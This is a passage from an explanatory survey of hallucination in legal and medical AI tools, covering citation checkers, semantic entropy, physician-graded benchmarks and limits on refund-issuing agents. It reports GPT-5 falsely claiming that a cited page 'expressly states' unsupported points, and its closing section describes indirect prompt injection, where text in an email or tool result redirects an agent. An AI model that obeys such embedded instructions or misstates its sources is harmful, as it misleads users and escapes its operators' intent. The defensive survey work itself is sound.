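The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. For example, if a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, a "yes" citing the 2015 case that established the right is accurate. A "yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the statement is true. A "yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer.

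| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4, which answered from memory without document search, hallucinated more often than all three tools. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The benefit of document search was also smaller than the table suggests. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. When the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low mostly because it abstained.

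Answer length explains part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more statements that could be false. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same chance of error per word, about 31% of them would have contained a hallucination, still well below Westlaw's 44%. Longer answers also take longer to check, so a designer could start by limiting answer length to reduce both errors and checking time.

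The causes of the hallucinations also differed. Poor search contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers inferred them without access to the products' inner workings. Even so, a better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

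The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI did, however, accept the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage, which she had joined. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the tool attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright.

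### The companies' replies and the age of the test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reasonably objected that the "nearly zero" remark was about that tool, not Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters then granted access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of its LexisNexis rival.

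LexisNexis objected that the definition of hallucination was too broad and said its own analysis had found a much lower rate. It promised only that a linked citation leads to a real document, and by that standard the answer about the fictional judge contained no hallucinations. The narrow definition is useful for testing one component, but a lawyer who relies on the citation needs the broader one.

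Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on questions like those its customers ask, and that the researchers had used types of question it rarely or never saw. Both sets of figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They were testing whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, and a few dozen hallucinations are enough to show that it had not. The 90% figure would be more relevant to a law firm, but nobody outside the company could check it because the company did not publish the questions or the grades.

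The products have also changed since the study. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the test also predates both companies' newer assistants, Protégé and the August 2025 release of CoCounsel, and advises reading the study with caution. The percentages therefore don't show how the current products perform. The types of failure are more likely to have persisted. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although the cited authorities were real. Better models should misread fewer passages, but they can't make up for passages the search missed.

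### A comparison with lawyers

A later test produced much more favourable results. For *VLAIR* (2025), six law firms helped the benchmarking company Vals AI write 200 research questions typical of private practice. Vals AI later discarded one because of a mistake. Three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

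The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the specialised tools' average, and the lawyers scored 71%. The specialised tools scored higher on sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the test compared two kinds of document search and did not measure how much search improves a model's performance. The results suggest that a private legal database improves the citations more than the answers.

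Graders gave partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. The lawyers lost marks for short answers that left out elements of the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products, which may matter more than the average score in high-stakes use. The questions specified which jurisdiction the tools should search, which removed a common way of finding the wrong law. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

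LawSites reported that the largest sellers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the study, and that a third large company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI let every company withdraw its product before the results appeared, so the published scores may favour products that did well. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was a customer. The study is good evidence that AI tools could match lawyers on typical research questions by mid-2025, but it did not cover the products that most American lawyers already had.

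### Checking citations after the draft

If the writing stage always produces some errors, an automatic check afterwards might catch them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) first asked whether better models would make such a check unnecessary. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations from the drafts. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name belonged to a different case.

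The error rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The newer models also put more citations in each document, so there was more to check. The series ends in late 2025 and covers only one company's models, so it cannot show how the models of 2026 perform. But it is a reason not to assume that each new model will make fewer errors of this kind than the last.

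Liu and colleagues then built a test for language models that check legal text for errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The errors were nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. Another 300 items contained models' descriptions of what a case had decided. The researchers tested most of the checkers both alone and as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database.

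Two numbers describe a checker. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A checker that flagged everything would have perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 score combines them in a way that rewards a checker only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic running the model Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score at 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. An agent running GPT-5 had a higher recall of 84.4%, but its precision of 40.8% brought its F1 score down to 55.0%. For every 100 real errors, Claude Code would catch about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms, while the GPT-5 agent would catch about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms.

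F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a law firm may care more about recall. If a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can lead to a court penalty, the GPT-5 agent could be the better choice despite its lower F1 score. People would have to keep reading its flags, though, and a larger share of them would be false in real briefs, because errors should be rarer there than in the test excerpts.

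#### The right case and the wrong page

Errors in page numbers were the hardest for every checker to catch, and the GPT-5 agent caught only 53% of them. This was partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Page numbers often exist only in the commercial databases.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page and asked only whether it supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, GPT-5 accepted a substituted page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City as support for a claim about judging a company's statements in context.

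The models seem to have checked only whether the page was on the right topic. More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. A stricter instruction to check the page itself raised the share of wrong pages caught in these opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but false alarms also rose, in one model from 12% to 36% of valid citations. A wrong page in the right case is often a clerical slip, and some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance. The result is still worrying, because a checker that cannot distinguish the casino page from the right one is not really checking whether the page supports the claim.

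#### Missing support and contradiction

Checkers did far better on another test. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used a language model to help write 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. They gave seven models each claim with the full decision and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. Its score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used it to build the test.

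The task was easier than Verma's in one important way, since support could appear anywhere in the decision and not just on one page. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. The hardest claims mentioned a plausible precedent that was absent from the decision. Models can check a contradicted claim against a specific sentence, but to reject an unaddressed one they must establish that nothing in the decision supports it.

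Some of these mistakes are debatable. One decision cited a traffic law only by number, and a claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. Most models marked the claim as supported. The test counts that as an error because the description came from the models' general knowledge, though many lawyers would accept it.

There were only 8 claims that all seven models got wrong, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models. But a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone, because at least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims. Sending every disagreement to a person would catch more errors but create more work.

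### What software can settle

Some of these questions have answers that ordinary software can look up, and others need someone to interpret a text.

| Question about a citation | What software can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist under that name? | Look it up in a database | The database may lack a real case |
| Does the quotation appear on the cited page? | Search the text of the page | The text or page numbers may be unavailable, or the quotation may mislead out of context |
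| Has a later court overruled the case? | Consult a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each case | The warning may concern a different point of law |
| Does the case support the claim? | Have a model compare them and flag doubtful ones | The model may accept a page on the right topic |
| Does the case govern this dispute? | Filter by court and date | Choosing between conflicting authorities takes legal judgement |

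Verma concludes that database lookup largely solves the problem of invented cases, but an application needs to respond carefully when the lookup finds nothing. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 132 correct citations were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as hallucinated, while the GPT-5 agent searched elsewhere and marked 25%. An application should therefore label a citation it cannot find as unverified and let a person decide whether it is false. LexisNexis used a similar approach in 2024, when a missing link meant that the software could not confirm the citation.

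A simple tool can also do better than a language model at checking quotations. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim that contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, and a plain text search would have caught those errors. Designers can extend this check by requiring the model to copy out the passage that supports each claim. Software can then confirm that the passage exists, and a reader can compare it with the claim.

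An answer can pass the factual checks and still be wrong. The outdated answer about abortion law cited a real case, and the citator showed a positive symbol beside the case. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to read the passage and know that the law had changed. Magesh and colleagues note that checking every statement by hand uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted as a checker, its explanation included the claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A reviewer who read only the explanation would be more confident in a false citation, so the interface should show the cited text first.

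## Experiments on automatic checks in medical tasks

Medical advice often has no source page for a citation checker to compare it with, because the right answer depends on the patient. Researchers have therefore tested checks that need only the model itself or a second model.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when someone repeats the question. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* how to detect hallucinations from this variation, using a measure called semantic entropy. It works as follows:

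1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a second, smaller model often makes that judgement.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p, and combine the shares into one number.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example with four answers to a question about Canada's capital: "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". They form three groups, since the first and last mean the same thing. The formula, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, is

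semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose a model answers a question about a dose ten times. If eight answers agree and the other two each give a different dose, the entropy of the answers is 0.28, using logarithms to base 10. If the answers split four, three and three, it is 0.47. An application with a cut-off of 0.3 would show the answer in the first case and withhold it in the second. But ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. If the training text repeated an outdated dose many times, the model may give that dose all ten times and pass the check.

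Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested discrete semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. They put each question to GPT-4o 15 times, had GPT-4o group its own answers by meaning, and withheld the answer if the entropy across the groups was above 0.3. This filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 it still answered. It removed about 262 of the 341 wrong answers and about 110 of the 365 right ones.

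The result is less impressive when broken down by type of question. Of the 334 answers that passed, 294 only identified the kind of scan, the plane of the image or the organ. A fixed rule that restricted GPT-4o to those basic questions would have produced 375 answers, 74% of them right, without repeated sampling. Questions about abnormalities matter more to a patient, but only 11 of the 125 answers to those passed the filter, and 7 of the 11 were wrong. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was more consistent on these questions but no more accurate, so 31 of its answers passed and only 3 of those were right.

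*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) points out that repeated sampling also takes a lot of computing. In the radiology experiment, each question cost about $0.72, mostly because grouping 15 answers took 210 comparisons. The wait doubled to about six seconds. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) describes a method that takes less computing and is meant for short answers about medical images. It needs three passes through the model, compared with 20 or more generated answers for semantic entropy.

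Other researchers have tried to make the measure more reliable. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewords the question as well as repeating it, because the score otherwise depends on which answers happen to come up and on how the software groups longer ones. This method detected hallucinations better than earlier methods on two standard sets of questions. *VIHD* (2026) combines answers about the original medical image with answers about a partly masked copy. These changes may expose some errors that plain repetition misses, but they will not catch a mistake that the model repeats for every rewording.

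### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Designers can also have the application tell the model to reason step by step before answering, a common technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested this instruction on 11 models and seven medical tasks, and found it significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so the instruction eliminated at least three-quarters of that model's errors.

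Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to gaps in knowledge. Document search does little to help when a model has all the facts but attributes a symptom to a drug the patient took only after the symptom began. Special training in medicine didn't help either. The median share of answers free of hallucinations was 51.3% for the four medical models and 76.6% for the seven general ones.

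Instructions can also make a model less likely to accept a user's mistake. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 patient cases, each written to include one invented test, sign or disease. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models routinely elaborated on the invented detail. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly. Before relying on such a warning, a hospital should also check how often it leads the model to dispute true details.

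### Errors in consultation notes

The most detailed record of how instructions affect a model's output comes from a study of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, revising the instructions or the sequence of steps in most of them. Each experiment produced notes on 25 consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

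Across 450 notes, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, and the model omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions, but omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for most of the major errors (286 omissions and 84 hallucinations). Some hallucinations reversed what the doctor or patient had said, mostly in the treatment plan, where colleagues look for instructions.

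Hallucination rates depend heavily on whether they count sentences or notes. The 1.47% rate represents 191 sentences, which could be spread across as many as 42% of the notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in counting probably explain part of that range. A buyer should ask how many notes contain a major error, since clinicians sign whole notes.

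Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One early version warned the model that "Every decision you take is life or death". A later version dropped the warning and gave concrete rules, such as recording important negative findings, listing each medicine with its dose and frequency, and marking a problem's status as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. In 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. A separate series produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records. In that series, revised instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0, but total hallucinations only from 4 to 3.

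When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with the early version above. Splitting a task into small steps had worked well for the Towers of Hanoi, but a list of separate facts probably loses the connections between them, such as which side effect led the patient to stop which drug.

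These results come from mock consultations and one older model, and the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving. They revised and tested the instructions on the same few consultations, so the best versions may do worse on new ones. Clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Every change to the instructions needs a new test, even if it sounds like an obvious improvement.

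Careful instructions and human review may still leave too much risk. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers instructed the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for this task and displayed the recorded vital signs directly.

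### How NOHARM measures harmful advice

A note can be checked against a transcript, but treatment advice has to be checked against a standard of good care. Wu and colleagues built such a standard for the NOHARM benchmark. The potential for severe harm on this benchmark ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

The researchers started from 4,356 written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. Three physicians picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields, from allergy to lung disease. The researchers changed details that might identify a patient. To produce the 1,000 variants, specialists then chose ten alterations to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

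The team listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations. They merged 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, and three physicians rated each one. On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, which makes the severe-harm rates conservative. However, the list probably lacks any action that none of the eight models suggested, so the benchmark can't count a failure to recommend such an action as an omission.

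One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grading software found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker answer. It advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Its plan sounds careful and includes close monitoring, so a busy doctor might well accept it.

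#### Clinical products against general models

The four clinical products in the study search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. As a group, they made the fewest severe errors and were less affected than general models by irrelevant changes to a case. The differences among the four were not statistically significant, but their makers have still claimed the top result. AMBOSS says its product had the 2.9% rate, the lowest in the study. In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) claims first place for Doximity.

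Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about clinical products in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The version in *Nature Medicine* compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks.

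The two studies used different tests, so both results could be correct. Standard medical benchmarks mostly test knowledge, which the best general models already have, while NOHARM rewards complete advice, which the clinical products seem tuned to give. Scores may also depend on how a product is accessed. Clinical products scored lower when Wu and colleagues typed in cases by hand than they did through automated access, although the tests took place at different times. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to test the version its doctors will use.

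Neither comparison isolates the effect of document search, because the products also differ from general models in their instructions and probably in other ways that their makers don't disclose. A fair test would give one model the same cases with and without search.

### Review by a second model

NOHARM also tested whether adding a review by a language model makes advice safer. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In serial review, a second model receives the case and the first model's answer, then revises that answer. In parallel review, several models answer independently and another model, the integrator, combines their answers.

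The gains from adding models depended on having a strong model in the last position. A poorly chosen sequence could make the advice worse, probably because the last model can delete correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Reviewing another model's answer worked better than self-review, by an average of 2.6 percentage points on an F1 score that gives severe errors more weight. Teams of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outperformed self-review by a single company's model, probably because their errors overlapped less. The advantage was modest, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of companies.

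#### Councils of models in ophthalmology

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested three councils of four models each on 100 written cases of eye disease. The four models in a council answered each case independently, then ranked the four answers without seeing which model had written which. A designated chair read the answers and reviews and wrote the final response. Each council therefore needed nine model calls per case instead of one.

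| Council | Correct diagnosis, average member | Correct diagnosis, council | Potentially harmful answers, average member | Potentially harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

Every council beat its average member, but the more useful comparison for a hospital is with the best member. GPT-5.2, which belonged to the council of faster models, gave potentially harmful answers in about 9% of cases on its own, compared with the council's 16%. It also did about as well as the council of leading models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberating with weaker models may make a strong model's answers worse. A council makes most sense for an organisation that has to use weaker models, for example because patient data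 must not leave its own computers.

Councils gave harmful answers less often than single models. Harmful answers that included a wrong recommendation fell from about 17% to 6% of all answers, and those that were harmful only because of an omission fell from about 14% to 10%. Omissions made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for single models, because the councils were better at removing bad advice than at adding what was missing. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may drop relevant findings on which its members disagree.

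The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from discussion, because it had no comparison with a single model that used the same amount of computing to answer the case several times and then revise its work. Such a model might have improved as much. As in the council study, using several models reduced errors in stroke care, but many remained. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, replacing one model with several reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%, which is still far too high for emergency care.

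### Good advice that physicians left unused

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with access to only conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with access to anything they liked, including clinical AI products. The same software graded the 606 plans and the models' answers.

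The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but the gains were modest, and their plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Some physicians didn't use the AI. Those who used it wrote better plans than those who didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it. Physicians who consulted the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and longer conversations did not produce better plans.

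In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians then left out of their plans. If they had added all of these recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4. This suggests that the physicians and GPT-5.4 each caught things the other missed, but the combined score was calculated after the fact. The scoring also favors completeness, while a physician may leave out a sensible test because the patient has already had enough tests. An interface could at least list the recommendations missing from a draft plan and let the physician accept or dismiss each one.

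### What the scores can show

All these results depend on how the graders mark an answer. NOHARM's graders mark strictly when an answer only implies an action, which inflates the number of omissions. This matters less when comparing systems, because the same standard applies to all of them. Wu and colleagues also considered whether long answers score well merely by mentioning more actions. When they penalised excessive length, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

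A language model can match physicians as a grader if its task is specific enough. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 1,410 judgements about whether an answer contained a particular action, the NOHARM software and physicians had a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. OpenAI's models also ranked highest when Claude and Gemini did the grading, so a grader's preference for its own company's style doesn't explain the ranking.

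Agreement drops when the grader must judge harm more broadly. In the ophthalmology study, agreement between two grading models was 0.86 on whether the diagnosis was right, but only 0.60 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.37 on how severe the harm would be. The harm rate for the leading single models was 22.5% with the first grader and 33.2% with the second. Councils were still safer than their average members by both graders' scores, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any of the percentages in the table.

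*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) tried to reduce such differences by using five models as graders and taking the median score. Each grader had its own bias. Gemma 3's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for factual harm were less than half the average. The median prevents one or two unusual graders from deciding the result, but it can't correct a bias that most of them share. One of the five graders had also written the answers under review.

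Their study also left out 151 of the 3,000 questions because the model returned an empty answer. That is reasonable for a study of what models write, but in a clinic, an empty answer to an urgent question would be an omission. Excluding empty answers could make a model that returns them more often look safer.

Even a perfect grader would measure only potential harm. NOHARM's errors would injure someone only if a clinician followed the advice as if it were complete and nobody noticed the problem in time. A doctor who reads an answer that omits follow-up may arrange it anyway. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of injury in practice. The cases were also unusual, mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the figures may not apply to routine visits or hospital wards.

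The 37% figure for doing nothing needs the same caution, because a doctor who gets no answer from an assistant will usually examine the patient again, look up a guideline or call a colleague. Beating that figure shows that the advice is better than no care, which is a low standard for a product. Physicians working without AI are a more useful comparison, but even the randomised experiment graded their written plans and did not follow any patients. According to the journalist Spichak, clinicians regularly use both general and specialised AI, but there is little independent evidence on whether either improves patients' outcomes.

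## Limiting what an application can do: fixed formats, permissions and approvals

Clearer instructions, document search and second reviewers can make errors rarer, but some still get through. When an application can also issue refunds or change records, its designers can reduce the harm from these errors by limiting what it can do, though this doesn't make the model more accurate.

### A refund, from request to payment

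*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot that can answer questions, file returns and cancel orders. Suppose a similar assistant can issue refunds, and a customer writes that the lamp in her last order arrived broken. The order contained a $40 lamp and a $90 chair, so the correct refund is $40.

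The assistant has to fill in a form with the order number, the item, the amount and a reason code. Software can enforce this format through constrained decoding. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one the software rules out every token that would break the format. This prevents the assistant from writing "about forty dollars" in the amount field, but it can still write 400 instead of 40, since both are valid numbers.

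Ordinary code can catch that error. Before issuing a refund, the code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it includes the item, that nobody has already refunded the item, and that the amount is no more than the price paid. A $400 refund fails the last check, but a $90 refund for the chair passes them all, because the customer did buy the chair and the checks don't cover which item arrived broken.

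A better design leaves out the amount field. The model picks the item and the code copies the price from the order, so the model can still pick the wrong item but can't get its price wrong. The drawback is that the assistant can't offer a partial refund for a scratched item, so a person has to handle those requests.

Other limits apply to refunds that pass these checks.

| Limit | Errors it stops | Errors that pass |
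|---|---|---|
| Maximum of $100 per refund and $2,000 per day | A mistaken refund for a whole dining set, or thousands of refunds in one night | The $90 refund, and others like it up to $2,000 a day |
| Least privilege, meaning access only to what the task needs | Refunds on other customers' orders or to a new bank card | A wrong refund to the right customer |
| Trial on a test copy of the order database | Errors that happen often | Rare errors, and those that only live data brings out |
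| One-day delay in which staff can cancel the payment | Errors that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody reports |
| Approval by a member of staff | Errors that the approver recognises | Errors that the approver waves through |

With the daily maximum, the shop knows it can lose at most $2,000 a day from refunds, whatever the model does. A trial gives weaker assurance, because if one refund in 1,000 goes wrong, 100 trial refunds have about a 90% chance of showing no error. The delay helps only if someone notices the error, and a customer who is about to receive $90 instead of $40 may not complain.

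Patient records need stricter limits. Suppose an assistant changes the 78-year-old woman's dose to 5 mg when it should be 2.5 mg. Both are valid doses, so the error fits the required format and probably passes a maximum-dose rule. The database can restore the old entry, but that doesn't help if she has already taken the wrong dose. A hospital could therefore keep the assistant's medication changes as drafts until a clinician signs them, but let it update a phone number directly.

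### Whether a fixed format lowers answer quality

Many models answer less accurately when they have to follow a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic, to be answered in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON, which uses labelled fields. For the six open models, which anyone can download, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. On average, each lost 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the instructions asked for a format, and 2.3 to 8.7 points when software also enforced it.

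Three of the four commercial models scored no lower on average when the instructions only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when software enforced XML, another format with labelled fields. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the format but contained no answer.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a longer form that also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that reached the length limit, while GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as high. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku 4.5, probably because their forms were much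 simpler.

Requiring JSON can also make stronger models less accurate on problems near the limit of their ability. On competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or 7 fewer correct answers out of 133. On easy school mathematics, no model in Fan's tests lost more than 4 points with JSON. The format therefore probably makes little difference when a model fills in a refund form, but it might reduce accuracy when the model writes a complicated treatment plan.

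Researchers disagree about the effect of enforcement itself. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcing a format can't lower accuracy if the instructions and reasoning stay the same and the right answer fits the format. Suppose a model gives the correct reason code a probability of 60%, a wrong code 30%, and text that isn't a code 10%. Enforcement removes the last 10%, which raises the correct code to about 67% and the wrong one to about 33%. The application is right more often, but its remaining errors all look valid. In tests on open models, enforcement matched or improved on unconstrained output under the same instructions, with gains of up to 17.4% when it also ruled out impossible values.

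The proof also shows that enforcing a format does harm when none of the permitted answers is correct. If the form has no code for a recalled product, the model has to choose a wrong one, so a list of permitted answers should include an option that passes the case to a person.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy in three models, by 1.2 points in one and by 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. I don't see an obvious way to reconcile this with the results of Nguyen and colleagues. Developers can find out how enforcement affects accuracy in their own application by testing its model with and without it.

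The best-supported remedy is to let the model reason in free text and fill in the form afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues found that it gave significantly better results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse results in 2, though it required a second model call. Forcing the model to submit the form immediately had the worst effect. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because it filled in the fields without working through the problem. An agent that must call a refund tool before reasoning about the request might do equally badly.

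### Text that can redirect an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. A sentence in an email can therefore act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls it indirect when the instruction is hidden in outside content, such as a document, a web page or the result from a tool. The damage depends on what the application can do. The same sentence may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

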